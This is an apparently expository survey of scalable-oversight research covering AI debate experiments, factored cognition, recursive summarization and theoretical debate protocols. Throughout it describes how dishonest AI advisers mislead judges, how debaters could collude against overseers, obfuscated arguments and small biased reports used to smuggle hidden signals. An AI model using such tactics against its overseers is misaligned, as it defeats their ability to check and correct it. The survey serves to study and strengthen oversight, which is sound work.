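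Two studies from 2025 used AI judges and also hid the source from them. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the debating models' instructions without changing the models themselves. They started with 35 debating strategies for QuALITY questions, in families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Over 20 generations they kept the strategies that won most often in each family and had a model write variations on them.

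Judges were again more accurate when the strategies were more successful, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test. But that test used only ten questions, and including strategies from all the families, even one that the researchers deliberately bred to argue badly, probably strengthened the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations. If selection goes on for longer, the winning strategies may therefore no longer be the honest ones.

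In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid an image, instead of a text, from the judge. Two models that could see the image debated a question about it, and a language model that could not see it was the judge. The judge had each debater's description of the image but no verified evidence. The two models debated only when they disagreed, and each defended its own answer.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, but the advantage depended on which model was the consultant. On the questions where the weakest of the four models disagreed with another, the judge's accuracy was 46.5% with that model as consultant and 59.3% with debate. For the strongest model, the figures were 59.9% and 60.5%. A more capable consultant was more useful in this experiment because it argued for its own answer, which was right more often. In the other experiments,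 the danger came from an adviser's skill at defending an answer that somebody else had chosen.

### Why the timed tests came out differently

These results differ from those of the timed experiments partly because the comparison groups differed. Parrish and colleagues gave some judges arguments and others the story and helpful extracts. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which is much easier to beat than genuine extracts that the judge can look up.

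Judges did best with quotes alone in both kinds of experiment. This was true of the judges in the 90-second test and of the AI judge that Khan and colleagues tested, in both consultancy and debate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because transcripts without them would be unnatural for people to read. In a survey of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes. The arguments may still help people follow an unfamiliar story, but neither kind of experiment shows that they improve accuracy once the judge has well-chosen passages from both sides.

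Michael and colleagues proposed three reasons for the difference: the source was hidden from the judges, the debates were longer, and the judges could ask questions. The debaters' skill is a fourth possibility.

Hiding the source has the most support. Michael and colleagues suspect that the timed judges could learn so much from skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments, and some of those judges said they had ignored the arguments. But debate can help without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about obscure scientific topics, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They knew little about the topics and had no source to search, so the important factor may be whether the judge has another good way to reach the answer.

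A direct test would show the same finished debates to three groups of judges. One group would have no access to the story, one would have 90 seconds with it, and one would have five minutes. Each group would need a comparison group that had the same access and saw the quotes but not the arguments. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

The length of the exchange explains much less. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters lie less when the opponent might always get another turn. But Khan and colleagues got good results from debates fixed at three rounds. When they varied the number of rounds from one to six, AI judges were most accurate after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate with more rounds. The timed experiment with rebuttals also gave judges a second round, without success.

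Two papers on other kinds of task report different results on rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal during training partly made up for a weaker judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge can't compare the opening arguments unaided.

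Questions from the judge do not seem to be necessary either. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were, on average, equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. AI judges did slightly worse when another AI model asked questions during the debate. Questions clearly helped in the Pashkov debate, where the honest debater produced the invoice after the judge asked how the framing had worked. They may also be more useful to people who are still learning the format. In early trials without questions, run by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued in circles and judges stayed confused about basic points.

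Judges are more accurate when the debaters are more skilled. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study did worse with debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4. Arnesen and colleagues' four-point gain from training debaters also suggests this. But poor writing doesn't seem to explain why arguments failed in the timed experiments.

Skill may not fully explain why Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate with GPT-4. In an early trial with 567 judgments, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, without selecting the best of several arguments, and debate still did better than consultancy. However, they had not yet matched the amount of text in the two formats, which may have favoured debate. Their questions and their instructions for the model also differed from those of Michael and colleagues. Michael and colleagues could easily have missed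 a moderate difference, since they had only 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

### What a few quotes can and cannot carry

Judges of human debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story and reached 84% accuracy, compared with an estimated 92.5% for people who had read all of it. For questions like these, a small selection of passages can replace most of the reading, provided that someone who knows the whole text has a reason to pick the right ones. But these questions suit the method, because a few sentences settle many of them and the judge can understand those sentences immediately. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information does not reduce the judge's ability to reason. An overseer of a difficult program, by contrast, may see the right lines and still not understand them.

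Michael and colleagues raise a related doubt about knowledge that rests on a very large number of examples, such as an expert's intuition. Even an honest adviser may be unable to convey it in a short list of quotes. Khan and colleagues also leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is much larger than a short story, as in a dispute that draws on the scientific literature.

A longer source makes a lone adviser particularly hard to check. In the Pashkov consultancy, a 500-character quote covered about 120 words and punctuation marks. If the judge had asked for a random passage of that length, the chance that it contained the whole sentence about the invoice in the car would have been about one in 74. In a source ten times as long, the chance would be about one in 740. A judge can improve these odds by asking for the text around a suspicious quote, as in "Muck Man", but only if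 the adviser has quoted something near the sentence that matters.

Skilled advisers make the problem worse, though the evidence is less uniform than the early papers suggest. With human consultants, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one, if the two cases were equally common. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the figures were 87% and 74%. The human consultants, who were more skilled, were therefore more helpful when honest and far more misleading when dishonest, yet judges' overall accuracy was only six points lower with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. An overseer who relies on a single adviser is thus more likely to be misled by a dishonest one if that adviser is skilled, even when average accuracy hardly changes.

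Debate gives the overseer a second adviser who knows where the missing sentence is and gains by quoting it. This fails if the honest adviser overlooks the sentence, which was a common cause of wrong verdicts whether the advisers were humans or AIs. It also fails if the advisers stop competing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the overseer. An overseer who can't open the source would have little chance of noticing.

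## Dividing the reading among people or summaries

In the debates about hidden stories, each adviser had read the whole source, and the judge needed at least one of them to bring up the right passage. In another approach, many people, or many copies of an AI model, each read a small part, and the group combines their answers into a judgment of the whole, so no one has to read everything.

### Factored cognition

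The non-profit Ought studied this idea under the name factored cognition. Its researchers wanted to know whether people can solve a hard intellectual problem by splitting it into subtasks, and splitting those again, until each is small enough for someone to do without knowing anything about the rest. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call such subtasks self-contained. Someone working on a self-contained part of a physics problem would not need to know that the problem is about physics. Ordinary division of labour doesn't go this far, since an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows that the company is making a car.

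*Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, a summary of a 2023 course, describes a thought experiment in which a person with no training in physics has 15 minutes to answer a question about supersymmetry. The person gets 100 assistants, and each of them gets 100 more. Every assistant also has 15 minutes, so the whole group has about 2,500 hours. It is an open question whether they would find the answer.

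Ought (2018) built software called Mosaic for experiments of this kind, and limited the number of characters that could enter and leave each person's workspace. Some participants, called oracles, had all the background information. They answered the subquestions that people could clearly have broken down further, and left the other participants the ones where this was uncertain. This saves time, but a group that succeeds with oracles might have failed without them.

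### An overseer who sees only a sentence

Ought's work relates to amplification, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A person, or a model that imitates one, works on a task with many copies of itself. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with the new model.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano argues for showing each member of the group far less than it can handle. He worries about attacks, which are messages that make a reader stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Adding readers doesn't help, because the members are copies and an argument that persuades one will persuade the others. But if the group keeps breaking questions down until every piece is too simple to contain an attack, no member ever reads one.

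Dividing a question into pieces works only if the pieces are simpler than the question. Christiano's test is roughly that someone who sees only a piece shouldn't be able to guess the original question. For example, "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. By his rough calculation, if a question has 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about five bits of information about the question, so that the piece could have come from any of at least 32 equally likely questions.

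He also estimates how many different questions a member could safely face. One person testing a new question every 30 seconds would test about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would test two million. He expects people who deliberately look for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who pick questions at random, so the team could check the equivalent of about 10⁸ random questions. Christiano would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ different two-word strings and more than 10³⁰ eight-word strings. Most such strings are nonsense, so the permitted questions could be somewhat longer, but a member would still see little more than a sentence. A person restricted like this is called a low-bandwidth overseer.

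The group loses some of its abilities under this restriction. A translator relies on a feel for the language that they can't explain step by step, so if nobody may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the group may not know any French and can only suggest looking in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss because the group could still learn to consult outside experts, taking some care with their replies. He leaves open whether enough people reading this way could reason their way to anything or would get stuck.

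Splitting the work can also hide a danger that would be obvious to someone who saw all of it. In one of Christiano's examples, one member works out what the user wants and another works out which action would best achieve it. Each task is harmless on its own, but together the members form a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values instead of cooperating with the user.

Participants in Ought's experiments had ten minutes each, or a few hundred characters of text, which is far more than Christiano would allow. Success under those conditions would not show that his version works, but failure would be a bad sign for it, because people who can't do a task within those limits are unlikely to do it within tighter ones.

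### Passing a problem from person to person

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in an experiment based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a problem, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. Players could read everything their predecessors had left, but had limited time to do so.

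The players started 40 problems and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours is enough for 32 problems. But 15 of the problems had five players or fewer, so some chains ended before a lone programmer would have finished. They did not properly compare the relay with people working alone, and they conclude only that it is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

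The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem and made good progress. They failed because one line of code still contained a mistake when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and each player's ten minutes was not enough. This is discouraging for oversight, which mostly consists of finding other people's mistakes.

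One player wrote in the discussion beneath the write-up that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that reading them took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players labelled their notes to show what others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

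The project's leader wrote in the same discussion that the experiment had settled little about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been to blame. Ought did not continue with the relay.

### Judging one step of an argument

A later experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether a group could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. A staff member read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In either case, the same person then argued for the claim using several subclaims supported by short quotes. Someone else who had read the review added quotes that counted against each step.

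Some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. These judges saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of opposing quotes, taken from reviews of up to about 5,000 characters. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

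For comparison, other judges saw the claim with no evidence, or with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row looks good for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid false positives, although the group also rejected more than half of the true claims. But Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, to keep false positives rare. In the last row, a step passed if practically all the estimates were above 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the estimates to be above 50%, accuracy fell below 60%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The last row's small advantage over the middle one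 is also doubtful, because some of its judges had more text to read.

Nine false claims passed under the ordinary rule. In eight cases, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film is about high-school activists, and the quotes supporting it called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review show that they are adults, for instance by mentioning that one is a college graduate, but these hints were too scattered to fit in a 200-character quote. In another case, the subclaims together did not quite imply the claim, and the person rebutting it couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes.

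Under the same rule, the group rejected twelve true claims. For half of these, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review praised a film through a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine puts up with. The paragraph as a whole is admiring, but its individual sentences show little of that admiration.

Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some good arguments from bad ones but is brittle, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The claims also favoured the method, since staff who knew the experiment's purpose wrote them and were told to choose ones that suited arguments of this size. Ought expected better results from larger arguments and from rebuttals in people's own words.

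### Summaries of summaries

A group can also work in levels, with each level summarising what the level below has written. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, but the books averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until it had a single summary of the book. At each stage, its input also included some summaries of earlier parts of the book, as context for the story.

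The method also let people rate the model's work. Raters needed over 12 hours to read a book and at least another hour to write a summary of it. They could instead judge a single step in less than a fiftieth of the time, by comparing two summaries of the same section or of the same group of lower-level summaries.

*OpenAI Summarizing Books*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*. The reading times in the table are based on a speed of 238 words a minute.

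| Level | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 25,433 | 107 minutes |
| 72 summaries of sections | 5,809 | 24 minutes |
| 7 summaries of those | 692 | 3 minutes |
| Final summary | 116 | half a minute |

An overseer who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back to the play by reading the seven summaries, then the ten or so section summaries behind one of them, and finally one section of the play. That comes to about 2,000 words, or eight and a half minutes. Tracing can check what appears in the final summary, but the overseer can't trace an event that the model left out at the lowest level.

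To evaluate the summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 about 5% of the time and 5 about 15% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), summaries written by people averaged about 6. Most of the model's summaries were much worse. They often read like lists of events, and the model mixed up characters and gave too much space to the early chapters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

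Splitting the text directly caused some mistakes. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a growing love or resentment may appear only in small details, each too minor to include in the chapter summary.

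Raters could not catch such mistakes in higher-level summaries because they judged each summary only against the text directly below it. If a lower summary wrongly reported a proposal, a higher one that repeated it counted as accurate. Raters also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the individual steps, which is consistent with errors building up from level to level. Wu and colleagues wanted to let raters consult the original text, but this would have complicated the task, and the models' context windows were too short for it.

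Longer records need more levels of summary, and details can disappear at each one. *Romeo and Juliet* shrank by a factor of about six per level. At that rate, the 7.2 million words of the 13-million-token research run would need about six levels to become as short as the play's final summary. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each level, it has a 51% chance of surviving three levels and a 26% chance of surviving six.

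Summaries preserve details better if the model knows what the reader is looking for. In a small test, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the instructions at every level. By their own assessment, the final summaries contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model must process the whole book again for each new question. An overseer with five specific worries about a record would probably learn more from five such summaries than from one general one, though neither would help much with a problem nobody had thought of.

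Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up to summarise it. Human overseers still can't read everything, and layered summaries remain an obvious way to help them. The model in this experiment was summarising somebody else's writing, but an agent that reports on its own work may have reasons to leave things out.

### A fault in two places

The harm from splitting a record among readers is easiest to calculate for a fault that shows only when someone compares two passages. Suppose 20 readers each get an equal piece of the record, and each passage is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The second passage then has a one in 20 chance of being in the same piece as the first, so 95% of the time no reader sees both.

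The group could have somebody read every pair of pieces together. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, each a tenth of the record, so the group would read 19 times the length of the record in total. The 13-million-token run takes about 505 hours to read once, so reading every pair would take roughly 9,600 hours, or nearly five working years. If the fault only shows when someone compares three passages, the group would have to read every set of three pieces, which is 171 times the length of the record.

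The group reads less in total if each person reads more. With 21 pieces and 21 readers, each reader can take five pieces so that every pair of pieces goes to exactly one reader. The group then reads the whole record only five times. But each reader has about 120 hours of reading, and must still remember a passage from the first week when a matching passage appears in the third.

Asking questions would take far less work. In the earlier example of the skipped permission check, the person who sees the agent turn the setting on could ask what it does, and the person who read the function could answer in a sentence. A member of the team that summarised the novels suggested something similar in an online discussion of *Summarizing books with human feedback*. A model reading the second chapter could ask who an unfamiliar character is, and a copy that had read the first chapter would answer.

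This only works if the reader thinks to ask, and a long record may contain thousands of settings. The group could instead tell every reader in advance to list anything that affects permissions, then have one person compare the lists. If the lists came to 1% of the record, reading them would take about five hours. But someone still has to know beforehand that permissions matter.

### Whether better ways of dividing would help

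Some critics doubt that all understanding can be divided. *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* gives the example of a 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs whose play grandmasters helped coordinate. The summary also notes that some tasks, such as sorting a list, require a certain number of steps to be done in sequence.

Neither example is very strong evidence about divided reading. The amateurs could all see the whole board, so the game shows only that a large group may lack one person's skill. A task whose steps must be done in order takes longer, but different people can still do the steps. Translation and the admiring film review are better examples because in both, the meaning depends on reading many words together.

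Defenders of factored cognition can reply that the experiments tested only simple versions of it. Ought's arguments about films had at most two levels below the claim. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed Ought, acknowledged in a comment that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research. Stuhlmüller said larger experiments were needed and was planning to hire contractors for them. The book summaries used a fixed method of dividing the text, and the team member quoted above thought the team should have gone straight to more complicated methods.

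The reply is fair, as these results don't show that division fails in general. But judges' mistakes add up in larger arguments if a claim has to pass every step. Suppose each claim rests on three subclaims, and judges accept a sound step 90% of the time. With two levels there are four steps, and a true claim passes all of them 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Ought hoped to reach five levels, which would mean 121 steps. Even if judges accepted 99% of sound steps, only 30% of true claims would pass. For 90% to pass, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 1,150.

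Having several people judge each step reduces random mistakes, and a more forgiving rule would let more true claims through. Neither would help much with the most common cause of false positives in the film experiment, which was several judges overlooking the same missing evidence. Larger arguments would therefore need much simpler steps, and probably someone assigned to look for gaps between them.

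None of these experiments compared a divided group with one person who had the same total time and could read everything. Such a test could give ten people two hours each with a long text and give a single reader 20 hours with it. The text would contain the same mix of single-page and two-page faults as the memory test proposed earlier. If the team did worse than the single reader only on the two-page faults, dividing the reading would probably be the cause. A second team whose members could send one another short questions would show how much of that loss better communication can recover.

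## How little an overseer needs to read in theory

If a group divides up a long record, its members must together read the record many times over to ensure that at least one of them has read both passages in every pair. In theory, a single judge needs to read almost none of it if two opponents have read everything and one of them points to the right place.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an overseer must read using debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. A bit is a single yes-or-no value. The judge can inspect bits of the input and of the debate transcript, choosing each one based on what the earlier ones showed. "Correctly" means that the honest side can always win, whatever the opponent does. The measure does not count the length of the transcript, so the debaters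 may write as much as they like.

### Checking one step

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and Bob says she is wrong.

1. Alice writes down the running total after each number.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one line where the new total doesn't follow.
3. The judge looks up the previous total, the number added and the new total on that line, and does one addition.

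If Alice's final total is wrong, the running total must have first gone wrong on some line, so an honest Bob always has a line to name. If her work is right, any line Bob names will pass the check. Either way, the judge can ignore the other 999,999 lines.

The proof treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a fixed rule. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate. If there are s gates, his choice takes log₂(s) bits to express, because each bit halves the number of candidates. The judge reads those bits, then Alice's value for the gate and for its two inputs. The total is at most

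log₂(s) + 3.

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits to locate the step | Bits to check it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 million | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 3 | 43 |

As the full argument grows, only the address of the step to be checked gets longer. For a human overseer, that address could be a link to click. The overseer would then read one step and the statements it rests on, which might be a few sentences however long the full argument is.

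The judge can read so little because Alice writes out the whole computation. In another method from the same paper, nobody writes it out. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, and the judge reads the whole path. If a million-gate circuit is 1,000 layers deep, the judge may have to read about 1,000 bits instead of 23.

### From one circuit to every debate

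As *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains, Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the debate's length and the judge's work grow only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for all of these problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. They do this by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. In an ordinary debate, the judge might read the whole transcript and do a long calculation to decide who won. Instead, Alice can write out that calculation, and Bob can name the step she got wrong.

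The judge can't do much better than this. The first look-up is always at the same place, the second is at one of two places depending on what the first showed, and so on. With k look-ups, the judge can therefore reach fewer than 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so k must be at least about log₂(n), which is 20 for a million bits. A judge who picks places partly at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least 17 look-ups.

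The paper's estimate that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is too low, because "logarithmic" allows for a constant multiple. The formula gives 43 bits if the judge's calculation would take n² gates and 63 if it would take n³, both still tiny compared with the input.

### What the proof assumes

In theory, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one never misses a winning move. Human debaters do miss winning moves, as they did in the debates about hidden stories.

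Alice must also be able to write out her reasoning in full. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could check step by step is far too long for the AI to produce.

The question must break down into exact steps, such as lines of addition, that are either right or wrong. If the steps are ordinary sentences, a debater can change what they mean when challenged. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second. Each list is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

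Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, when they ran debates with people at OpenAI. Their remedy is also called cross-examination, but in their version a debater may question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no record of the later argument, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit. AISI wants researchers to test whether this helps in experiments with people, and notes that nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind. Barnes and Christiano instead had questions answered by a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

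Finally, the theory assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the step Bob names. Because the judge checks only one step, mistakes don't add up as they do when a claim must pass many judges. But Bob chooses the step, so even rare mistakes matter. If a judge misjudges one correct step in a thousand, a million-step argument contains about a thousand such steps, and a dishonest Bob has to name only one of them.

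### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of ideal debaters fails when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano also found this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in their debates.

The standard illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. Alice claims that it has none. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each is empty. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time. If he picks an interval at random, her claim about it is almost certainly true, and she divides it again.

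In practice, Barnes and Christiano's debaters managed to build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge can't distrust every long argument that Bob says has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound one. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, it looks complicated and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

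### Estimating instead of finding

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Bob's job easier. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims that together support it.
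3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice earns points when Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one and she has correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

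Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a sound argument. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can claim that exactly one is false and call each 99% likely. He then rejects a true conclusion, though his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish these two situations, so it rejects both arguments.

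An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. When the conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims being right, ρ is 100. Suppose instead the conclusion is "most studies find the drug effective", and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

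Under these rules, an honest Alice can win if she finds at least one sufficiently stable argument, but a dishonest Alice loses on average even if her argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the method less useful by causing it to reject some true claims, but it does not help Alice get false claims accepted.

This is a serious limitation for reviewing agent traces. The claim that an agent never weakened a permission check is as unstable as a claim can be, because a single exception makes it false. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough overlapping tests that no single test decides the result. For mathematical claims, which usually depend on every step, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

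According to the theorem, Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds him. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

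Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such training on QuALITY questions, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. It did not produce the honest behaviour the theory predicts. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou conclude that training does not find the strategies that win in theory. But they used a model with only about a billion parameters, and they trained Bob to match the AI judge's labels, although the protocol requires him to compete with Alice for points. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models or a more faithful version of the protocol. It does support the view in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a theory of oversight should centre on what models can learn.

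### Spot checks and sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, but he must understand the argument well enough to calculate the probability of picking each one.

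In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says 66 do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random would expose her about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 do, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, because a single bad paper would overturn her conclusion.

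When an argument has several levels, these chances multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single run of the debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs would catch it with 95% probability, and each run requires at most one human judgment. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000. A fourth level would multiply the material by 99 but the number of runs by only four, to about 770.

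So the amount the judge must read stays nearly fixed as the source grows only if Bob can find the flaw. If he has to sample, that amount grows too, but much more slowly than the source. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's answers but no information about how they reach them.

Their guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

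### True statements chosen for effect

Even a correct verdict leaves Alice some freedom, because there may be many honest ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is using only true evidence, chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate is not about the cause, and Bob has no reason to object if the bridge really is unsafe.

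In one version of cross-examination, Alice reports a probability at each step of a computation. Bob has to tolerate small errors because both of them estimate these probabilities from samples. Alice can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction to signal something about a hidden question. These shifts hardly affect her chance of winning, but the information they carry builds up over the debate.

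The paper's formulas permit only very small shifts, each less than 1/2,400 even in the most favourable case. The information conveyed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so Alice would need several million steps to convey most of what there is to know about the hidden question. This is a rough estimate because the formula leaves out a constant factor. An adviser using ordinary language has far more room to choose and frame evidence than these formulas allow.

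As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over many recent steps. A 100-step window can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a single-step check can reveal. But the judge then has to examine the whole window, which gives up some of the savings in reading.

### Predictions to test with people

*Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether debates between real language models follow the logarithmic pattern. The most direct test with people would keep the amount the judge reads fixed while the source grows. Researchers could prepare worked calculations or program traces of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 words and plant one flaw in half of them. QuALITY would be unsuitable because its texts are all fairly short. The judge would see only the step that Bob names and the lines it depends on, up to 200 words, which is 4%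 of the shortest source and 0.04% of the longest. If the theory applies to people, the judge's accuracy should be about the same at all three lengths.

A person would need 35 hours to read the longest source, so the experimenters could tell an honest Bob where the flaw is, which would make him the ideal debater that the proof assumes. In a second group, Bob would know only that a flaw exists. If accuracy falls with length in the second group but not in the first, the difficulty is in finding flaws, and giving the judge more to read would not help much. When a source has no flaw, a dishonest Bob should name the correct step he thinks the judge is most likely to reject. Comparing the judge's error rate on those steps with the rate on randomly chosen steps would show how much an opponent can exploit human mistakes.

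AISI has called for experiments on stability and for a trial of prover-estimator debate with people. A simple experiment could use the 99 papers, showing some judges an argument that rests on 66 of them and other judges one that rests on 50. Bob would object to both arguments as too sensitive, and judges should accept his objection only to the one that rests on 50. If they can't tell the difference, a dishonest Bob could defeat sound arguments just by objecting.

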